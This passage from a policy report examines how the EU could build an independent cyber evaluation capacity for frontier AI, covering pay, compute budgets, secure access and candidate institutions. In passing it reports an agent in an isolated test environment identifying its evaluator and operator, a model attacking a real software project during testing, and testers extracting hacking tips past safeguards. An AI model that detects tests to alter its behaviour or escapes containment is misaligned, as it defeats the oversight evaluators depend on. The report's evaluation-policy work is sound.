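*Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an August 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute (AISI), puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year (€75,000 to €167,000). AISI adds a "technical allowance" to a normal government salary to reach these figures. At the top level the allowance is £70,395, nearly half the total. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary, which saves AISI about £20,000 a year on each top-level post. An EU body with rigid pay scales could do the same if its staff rules permitted such an allowance.

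No public body can match the companies' pay. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most US government staff, and senior researchers five times the cap or more, according to FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many AISI employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages. AISI instead offers early access to unreleased models, direct influence on government and opportunities to publish. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told CEPA that AISI succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and top talent. A European body that paid public-sector salaries without offering similarly interesting work would probably struggle to recruit.

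Security vetting also limits who can be hired. AISI can hire people of any nationality, but the advertised post requires a clearance that normally calls for five years' residence in the UK. A European evaluator recruiting from the 27 EU member states would need a common rule on which countries' vetting it accepts. Without one, some staff might wait months for access to the models they were hired to test.

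Independence can also be expensive for the people involved. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and approaching $900 billion by May 2026. A European evaluator would also need to require people to sell such stakes, and some of the best candidates would refuse.

### Money to run models at length

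An evaluator that cannot pay for long test runs will underestimate what the strongest models can do. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million.

Single attempts are still fairly cheap. In tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Evaluation becomes expensive when many tasks are repeated many times, and longer tasks cost more. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A model uses thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work.

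Better planning can reduce the cost of testing. Evaluators usually fix the number of attempts in advance, so they may spend money on tasks whose success rate they already know well. The AI Security Institute describes an adaptive method that repeats each task only until its result is precise enough.

Using free computing from the companies would be a riskier way to save money. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new British biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits. Such credits may suit a laboratory that uses AI for research, but an evaluator that relied on them would let the companies it tests decide how much testing it could do.

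### Tasks and networks that no model has seen

According to its job advertisement, AISI's cyber team continuously builds more realistic cyber ranges and new private tasks whose answers no model could have learned in training.

Cybersecurity evaluations need major updates more often than IFP assumes. It expects evaluations to run for many years once built, so that engineers can move to other work. But The Last Ones could barely separate the leading models about three months after the first success on it, and GPT-6.2 Astra has already mastered Zero Energy. An evaluator that built one set of ranges and then disbanded the team would soon be unable to tell new models apart, because all of them would pass.

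The evaluator would also need to keep its tests from revealing who runs them. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some research. A model that recognises a test might behave differently, and the same clues could reveal an evaluator's confidential plans to the company that runs the model.

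### A secure site and secure access

A secure site has to prevent theft of the model and stop the model from reaching the internet. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during AISI's tests shows what can happen when the second safeguard fails. AISI says it now also uses frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment on its own equipment without owning a frontier model. A European team could therefore practise with open-weight models first.

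The most detailed published framework for protecting a company when outsiders test its model is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. It distinguishes three levels of access. With "black-box" access, the lowest level, a tester sends requests and sees the answers. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information or the ability to fine-tune the model. "White-box" access includes the weights, the training data and the development documents.

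They then rate how much each kind of access contributes to particular dangers. The table gives part of their matrix.

| What the tester can do | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests and read outputs | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Inspect the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Change the internals, including by fine-tuning | Medium | High | Medium | High |

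Most cyber evaluations fit the first row. A model can attack a simulated network while its weights stay on the company's servers, so the evaluator rarely needs the access that makes the weights easiest to steal. Fine-tuning requires more trust, and an evaluator could reserve it for models whose first results were worrying or puzzling.

The "High" rating for bypassing safeguards means something different when the tester is meant to receive a model without them. The main danger then is that someone steals the tester's login and uses the unrestricted model. Hurel and colleagues recommend established security principles, such as giving each person only the access they need, limiting how long it lasts and assuming a breach will happen. For example, an evaluator could give each member of staff a separate login that expires when the test ends.

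A company wants records of what testers do so that it can detect theft, but those records would also show the company the evaluator's private tasks. As a compromise, the evaluator could keep the full logs and let an independent auditor inspect them after a suspected breach.

The framework has limits as a guide for Europe. Google supported the project, and the 39 experts it drew on included people from frontier laboratories. The ratings are only indicative. Hurel and colleagues considered private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. A public body would face much the same technical risks, but its legal duties and handling of classified information would differ.

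### Access before release, time and the right to publish

Access to a model before its release gives defenders advance warning. A British minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" that had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CEPA reports that AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

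The New York Times reports that even AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models, although AISI advertises "privileged access to their development approaches". Companies may share some methods but withhold the details. Evaluators can run a range test without most of this information, but it helps to know whether the training data included similar tasks.

Testing a version of a model with fewer safeguards saves time and makes failures easier to interpret. AISI's specialists needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Testers who lack such a version have to do this kind of work for every model. If the model then fails a task, they still cannot be sure whether it lacked the ability or its safeguards held it back.

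The time needed for testing before launch depends partly on equipment. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. Thirty runs of that length would take 19 days one after another, but only about two days on ten copies of the range. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, thirty runs on ten copies would take more than five days. The provider would also have to allow ten long runs at once.

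Evaluators then have to check the results. AISI expected even its lightest tests to take one to two weeks, including quality assurance and reporting. A European evaluator should therefore ask for at least two weeks. With less, it could still warn authorities about an obvious jump in ability, but would have little time to look for faults in its own tests.

An independent European evaluator would need the right to publish its results so that others could use them. The New York Times reports that AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. If a provider could veto the results, European authorities might pay for a test and still have only American and British figures to cite. An access agreement could let the provider ask for a delay while it repairs a flaw, but not suppress a score. The evaluator should also be free to publish its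 test settings and say what access the provider refused.

### A rough annual budget

The following budget is this report's own estimate. It assumes a body that tests only cyber ability and examines 15 models a year, about the rate at which AISI worked from 2023 to 2025. The annual cost is

1.1 × (*N* × *c* + *M* × *T* × *p* + *R* + *S*),

where *N* is the number of staff, *c* the full cost of each, *M* the number of models, *T* the tokens used per model and *p* the price per token. *R* is the cost of new ranges and tasks, and *S* the cost of secure facilities. The factor of 1.1 adds 10% for outside experts and unexpected costs.

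**Staff.** The estimate allows €300,000 for each of 35 technical and 5 support staff. IFP assumes about $350,000 (€305,000) for a technical post in the US government, which it gets by multiplying salary by 1.8 to include overheads. With the same multiplier, an AISI salary of £110,000 comes to about €228,000, so €300,000 leaves room to pay more than AISI does.

**Computing.** For each model, the evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 100 narrow tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, and 30 attempts at each of four ranges, with 500 million tokens per attempt:

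(100 × 10 × 50 million) + (4 × 30 × 500 million) = 110 billion tokens.

Trying out prompts and tools and repeating faulty runs triples this to 330 billion tokens. The price is €1 per million tokens, slightly above AISI's $0.85 per million ($85 for a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6).

**Ranges and tasks.** Range builders rarely publish their prices, so the estimate assumes three new ranges a year, each requiring eight specialists for five months at €25,000 per person per month. It also assumes fifty new private tasks at €10,000 each.

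The €4 million for secure facilities, which includes premises, isolated servers and monitoring, is the least certain figure. It covers costs in a normal year and excludes the construction of a new site.

| Item | Calculation | Annual cost | Total budget if this item doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 × €300,000 | €12.0 million | €40 million |
| Computing | 15 × 330 billion tokens × €1 per million | €5.0 million | €32 million |
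| Ranges and tasks | 3 × €1 million + 50 × €10,000 | €3.5 million | €31 million |
| Secure facilities | Assumed | €4.0 million | €31 million |
| Outside experts and unexpected costs | 10% of the above | €2.5 million | – |
| **Total** | | **€27 million** | |

Staff account for about 49% of the total budget. The total is a little over a third of AISI's funding and slightly more than the cost of IFP's limited version of CAISI. The AI Office's cyber contract, reportedly worth €2 million, would fund the evaluator for less than one month.

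Computing could cost more than staff if prices or token use rose sharply. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley roughly estimates that each completed run of The Last Ones with Mythos Preview costs $2,900 to $3,500, including failed attempts. That is around $900 per attempt, or nearly €8 per million tokens if each attempt used 100 million tokens. At €8 per million, computing would cost €40 million and the total would reach €65 million.

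Longer tasks would also raise costs. If range attempts needed ten times as many tokens, the total would be about €54 million. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, models would be able to complete tasks ten times as long after 16 months, and evaluators would want ranges to match. More efficient models could offset part of the increase. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's. An evaluator should therefore be able to raise its computing budget during the year, while planning staff and facilities over several years.

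### What money cannot buy

| Requirement | Can money meet it? | Who else must agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Mostly | Authorities that set pay and vetting rules |
| Long runs | Yes | For closed models, the provider |
| Private tasks and ranges | Yes | Nobody |
| Secure premises | Yes | Providers and security agencies that must trust the site |
| Access before release | No | The provider and sometimes the US government |
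| Versions with fewer safeguards | For closed models, no | The provider and sometimes the US government |
| Time before launch | No | The provider |
| Freedom to publish | Only partly | The provider, if it attaches conditions to access |

EU law does not require companies to wait for European results before launching a model, so a European evaluator would still need their cooperation to get early access.

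Money can make that cooperation more likely. According to CEPA, AISI recruited people from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which helped companies trust it. Its testers also tell companies how they broke the safeguards, so the companies can fix them. A European laboratory with equally good staff and a secure site could offer similar help in return for access to a model.

Political backing also helps an evaluator get access. AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, spoke with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July 2026 the British government said the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. A European evaluator several levels down in an administration would find it harder to reach the people who decide on access.

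Even with its money, staff and connections, AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a larger budget could not have overcome the White House's request in September. A European evaluator should therefore reserve enough computing and staff time to start testing on the day a model becomes public.

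## Which institution should do the work?

The European Commission wants the EU to have its own capacity to evaluate AI models in 2027, but it has not said which institution will run it. The AI Office has the legal power to test models, but companies may share more with a laboratory that cannot fine them. National institutes are better placed to handle secret material, and private contractors can start sooner. No candidate does well on all of these criteria, so Europe will probably need both a laboratory without enforcement powers and an AI Office that can act on the laboratory's results.

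### Three measures for testing and access

The Commission's Action Plan of 7 July 2026, which cites AISI's research on its first page, contains three measures on testing and access: an evaluation capacity, a guidance document and a testing platform.

The evaluation capacity would measure what a model can do and how well its provider's protections work, but it would not certify models. It must cover cybersecurity and could cover biotechnology. The European Commission wants it to give early warning of new risks, support the AI Office and offer "a European choice" to providers that need an external evaluator under the Code of Practice.

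The European Blueprint for structured access, a guidance document, is due by the end of 2026. In it, the Commission and ENISA are to set out how companies can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. They plan separate criteria and security conditions for public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security firms and researchers. They also want companies to announce restricted releases early, so that Europeans can apply in time. Agreed conditions of this kind might have shortened ENISA's talks with Anthropic.

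The testing platform that ENISA and the JRC are building for defenders is also due by the end of 2026. A power company could use it to connect a model to a simulated grid and see whether the model tells real alarms from false ones. ENISA would control access to the platform and combine the results. It would adapt existing cyber ranges to save money and time, and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies that lend a range could receive combined results in return.

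The Commission keeps defensive testing on the platform strictly separate from the capacity's risk evaluations, and the two can produce opposite results for the same model. A model could find flaws and write good patches on the platform, yet be dangerous once somebody removed its safeguards. Another could break into networks easily but be useless to a hospital because it gives staff too many false alarms. The EU could therefore open the platform on time and still have no risk evaluation of its own.

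### Money, legal force and progress

The Commission gives no budget for any of the three measures. It mentions €200 million for AI and cybersecurity up to the end of the EU's current long-term budget, but that money is for research and development of security technology. Users of the platform are to pay their own costs.

The plan creates no new obligations and proposes no new legislation, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). A company can ignore the Blueprint without penalty, although the Commission hopes it will help providers find ways to reduce risk under the Code of Practice. Bertuzzi (2026) writes in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access. This describes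 the Blueprint fairly but is less fair to the evaluation capacity, which would give the EU something it lacks.

Progress by early December was modest. The European Commission had advanced furthest with its draft criteria for external evaluators. Its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a web page last changed on 24 November, still describes all three measures in the future tense. This is only weak evidence of delay, because the Commission may have updated the page without rewriting the text.

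The date for the evaluation capacity is also unclear. In a July press release, the European Commission (2026) expected it to be operational in 2027. In a factsheet from the same week, the European Commission (2026) appears to schedule only the launch of the call for applicants for that year. The difference matters because EU procurement is slow. At the pace of the AI Office's cyber contract, a call that closed in January 2027 would lead to an announcement in March 2028.

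### Six possible homes

The Commission has chosen to issue a call, which suggests that outside organisations will compete to build the capacity, but the plan does not rule out other arrangements. The table rates six of them. "Enforcer" means an authority that can penalise AI companies, mainly the AI Office.

| Home for the evaluator | Independent of companies / of the enforcer | Speed of hiring | Handling of secret material | Chance of access by consent | Cost |
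|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Yes / no | Slow | Good for business secrets, limited for national ones | Lower, but it can compel access | Low at first, because it already has staff |
| ENISA | Yes / yes | Probably slow | Some experience with restricted models | Good for defensive use | Moderate |
| New EU institute | Yes / yes, if the law says so | Slow to found, then depends on its pay rules | Depends on national governments | Unknown | About €27 million a year for cyber alone |
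| National institutes | Yes / not fully in Germany | Quick start from existing staff | Best | Good if separate from regulators | €60–75 million a year proposed for Germany alone |
| Contractors | Varies / yes | Fast | Depends on vetting | Varies | Lowest for a single task |
| Division of labour with Britain | Yes / yes | Little hiring needed | Strong, but Britain decides what to share | Best record, with interruptions | Low |

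These ratings are judgements, since none of the EU options has yet produced a published cyber evaluation of a frontier model.

### The AI Office and the problem of trust

Putting the evaluator inside the AI Office would link testing directly to enforcement. Staff who found a problem could tell lawyers in the same office, and the Commission could demand a model that the provider did not want to hand over. The Office would also need no founding law.

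But that closeness may discourage companies from sharing anything they don't have to. Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies have favoured evaluations by AISI because it has no regulatory power. That is plausible, but AISI also had more experience and better security than any EU body, and either could explain the preference. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model in May, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so not all companies refuse regulators on principle.

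The danger is greatest before release, when EU law gives the AI Office no general right to test models. A company that shares an unfinished model with a friendly laboratory may get useful advice, but sharing it with the regulator may hand over evidence for a future case against it.

Separating testing from regulation would also protect the accuracy of the work. A regulator that made a mistake like AISI's misconfiguration of Zero Energy would have a reason to defend the result if it were using the test to justify a restriction, whereas an outside laboratory would have less at stake.

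The AI Office's restrictive hiring terms are another disadvantage, but it still needs some testers of its own. Unlike a laboratory that relies on consent, it can demand access when a company refuses, and it can check whether a contractor's results are sound.

### ENISA's full list of duties

ENISA avoids the main problem because it doesn't supervise the companies that build models. It also has working relationships with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it knows the infrastructure Europe has to protect.

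But ENISA's access to Mythos 5 is reportedly for defence only, so the agency would probably need a new agreement with Anthropic before it could run a thorough risk evaluation. Anthropic might also become more careful about ENISA's existing access if it feared that a bad result would reach the AI Office.

The other difficulty is capacity. Six of the Action Plan's nine key actions involve ENISA. Besides the Blueprint and the platform, the agency is to write guidance, help modernise the handling of vulnerability reports, run a campaign to repair open-source software and support a competition for AI security tools. Giving it risk evaluations as well could delay work that defenders need sooner. A cybersecurity agency also lacks the staff to extend the evaluations to biology, which the Commission would like the new capacity to cover.

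### A new EU institute

A purpose-built institute could have its own pay scale, secure site and publication rules from the start. It would also give American companies one European laboratory to deal with instead of several.

On 16 November, two groups that advise the Commission on science and ethics issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They want Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI "independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them". A new institute would fit this recommendation, as would a network of national ones. Leaving the work to contractors that depend on AI companies for business would be harder to reconcile with it.

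Some members of the European Parliament have proposed permanent structures for AI and digital security, according to The European Conservative's *Europe's Cyber Wake-Up*. The magazine objects that every crisis seems to end with calls for more EU institutions, and it found the debate more revealing on energy, capital and talent. The objection has some force here, because a new evaluation agency would compete with the AI Office and the national institutes for the same small group of specialists.

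Founding an EU agency would also take time. Parliament and the member states would have to negotiate a regulation to establish it, and the Action Plan proposes no legislation. Governments would probably compete to host the agency. In Germany, Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken all sought to host the new national institute (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*).

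Even a well-funded EU institute could not insist on seeing classified test results or details of attacks on a government's networks, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. It could design its tests from public information, or rely on whatever each government chose to tell it. The second approach would make the tests more realistic, but it would work only if 27 governments trusted the institute.

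### National institutes and the German example

Germany started quickly by borrowing staff. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small core from the BSI and the Federal Network Agency was at work by early August, two months after the decision to found the country's AI Security Institute (DE-AISI). On 31 August the government announced that the institute would be based in Berlin for this first phase. France took a similar route. Wählisch notes that its institute brings together four existing organisations and has no separate legal identity. Neither example yet proves that borrowed staff can run a demanding cyber evaluation.

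The German government describes DE-AISI as a scientific body without regulatory powers, but both of its parent agencies can enforce rules. The Federal Network Agency is the centre of Germany's national enforcement of the AI Act, and the BSI has its own powers over information security.

Pralle and colleagues explain how this could frighten a company. Suppose Anthropic voluntarily told DE-AISI about a weakness in an unreleased model, and the information reached colleagues at the Federal Network Agency. If the agency needed the Commission's help for its own supervision, it could ask the Commission to use its powers over the model. Anthropic's cooperation would then have led to an investigation. To prevent this, Pralle and colleagues suggest that DE-AISI share only general findings with the two agencies and keep confidential details about individual companies to itself.

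Pay is the next obstacle. German law normally forbids a federally funded body from paying its staff more than comparable federal employees. The German digital industry association Bitkom wants the institute to pay salaries outside the standard scales and to follow the British model "as closely as possible", according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI safety institute*.

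Pralle and colleagues propose a limited company owned entirely by the federal government, following the example of the innovation agency SPRIND. A special law lets SPRIND decide for itself when it has compelling reasons to pay more, and lets it carry 30% of its annual federal funding into later years. Under the same rule, an institute with €60 million a year could carry over €18 million, for example to buy extra computing when several models appear at once. Parliament would have to grant the institute these exemptions, because they don't come with the company form. In July the government said it could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal form.

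The main advantage of a national institute is that it can work with secret information. DE-AISI is to advise the federal government, and its location in Berlin would make it easier to discuss classified material with ministries. It could also study dangers that the AI Act does not clearly cover. The Act defines systemic risk by a model's effect on the EU market as a whole, or by harm that can spread widely through it. A model unusually good at attacking one country's tax system might be an urgent national problem without meeting that definition.

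The cost of a national institute is harder to justify if every country builds one. Proposed budgets for DE-AISI range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, although that money would also pay for work on biological weapons and loss of control. Most smaller member states could not afford this and would still depend on another country's results, though these might be German or French instead of British.

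Sharing equipment would save relatively little. If three countries each built a cyber-only evaluator at the estimated €27 million a year, they would spend €81 million a year in total. Sharing one set of ranges and private tasks would save them about €8 million of that, less than a tenth. They would save more by dividing the models among them, but then nobody would repeat anyone else's test. A sensible compromise would be for one institute to test each model in full and a second to repeat only the results that might change a decision.

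Wählisch warns that without a clear division of labour, Germany risks producing overlapping research, competing assessments and confusion over who must respond to a serious threat. A network would therefore need a lead institute for each test and agreed rules for sharing results. He also suggests that an institute could advise national authorities on how to challenge assessments by AI companies or foreign institutes, a cheaper role that would suit smaller countries. For example, a few specialists who had read AISI's report closely could have told the European Systemic Risk Board that the simulated network had no active defenders.

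### Contractors and the question of who pays

Private and non-profit evaluators can hire quickly, pay market salaries and start work without a new law. The AI Office already uses them to build its cyber tests, through the Capgemini consortium. It also has a Network of Evaluators, which the European Commission says consists of people and organisations that agreed to join at workshops in December 2024 and April 2025.

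An evaluator's independence depends on who hires it. When the AI Office pays, it sets the questions and can choose a different evaluator next time. An evaluator that a provider hires under the Code of Practice has a reason to keep that provider as a customer, much like an accountant paid by the company they audit.

This could affect the planned EU capacity too, since the Commission wants it to support both the AI Office and the providers. The Commission has not said whether providers would pay for their evaluations. If they did, the capacity would need less public money, but its income would depend on the companies it evaluated. A fixed fee paid into a common fund would reduce that dependence, because no company could take its business elsewhere after a bad result. But the fund would work only if providers had to use the capacity, which the current plan doesn't require.

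Confidential work is also difficult to contract out. Each new firm needs vetting and a secure site, and it may lose its trained staff when the contract ends. A contract is probably the best choice for a single, well-defined task, such as building a simulated hospital, but it is one of the weakest for years of confidential work on unreleased models.

### Dividing the work with Britain

The cheapest way to get good results early would be to let AISI keep doing what it does well. Thurnherr and colleagues sort possible work by AISI and the AI Office into four levels of cooperation: collaborating on shared projects, coordinating separate ones, communicating results, and working alone where they must.

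For cybersecurity, AISI could run the first broad tests before a model's release, and an EU laboratory could repeat the surprising results or test systems that only Europeans use. The AI Office would do its own work whenever a result might lead to an order or a fine. This division would save specialists' time and give the companies fewer requests to answer. It would also address much of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's objection to inconsistent testing procedures.

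Such an arrangement has some political support. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) reports that the more than 100 experts the AI Office consulted saw cooperation with trusted partners in a similar position as a strategic opportunity. Britain fits that description, since it also depends on access to American models. The Commission wants model evaluation to be a priority in talks with partner countries, and the AI Office already works with AISI in the international network that Britain coordinates.

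But shared methods and good intentions do not oblige AISI to share its results. The G7 discussed a "trusted partners" framework for access at its June summit but had announced no concrete progress by the time the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote about the Action Plan. A formal deal would have to specify which results AISI must pass on, how quickly, and what happens when an American company or agency objects. Britain would probably refuse to promise anything that might endanger its relations with Washington.

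An agreement with Britain would also leave the EU exposed to the interruptions AISI suffered in 2026. If AISI lost access to a model, the EU would lose its first test of that model too. The division of labour would therefore work best alongside a European laboratory that could take over, even a slower or less experienced one.

### From a test result to a decision

An authority with legal powers has to act on the test results, whichever institution runs the tests. Wählisch points out that a company can cite government testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether they considered its response adequate. He wants Germany to settle in advance which authority can demand a correction and when DE-AISI must involve the AI Office.

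This demand conflicts with Pralle and colleagues' advice to keep confidential findings from regulators. Companies may stop cooperating if DE-AISI shares every finding with regulators, but if it shares none, it could discover a serious danger and have no way to make anyone fix it.

The Code of Practice makes complete secrecy unlikely. Unless a confidentiality obligation applied, a signatory that received a worrying report from DE-AISI would have to pass it on to the AI Office, even if the institute did not. Non-regulatory status therefore protects companies less than it seems to, unless they first obtain a promise of confidentiality, and evaluators should be reluctant to give one that covers serious dangers.

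A rule agreed before the test would be fairer to both sides. The institute could keep ordinary results and technical details confidential, but alert the AI Office if a model crossed a stated threshold, for example by taking over a defended network in most attempts without human help. The provider would know the threshold before it granted access, and would have a fixed number of days to respond. The AI Office could then decide whether to run its own evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act. Some companies might refuse these terms, and the EU could not make them take part before release.
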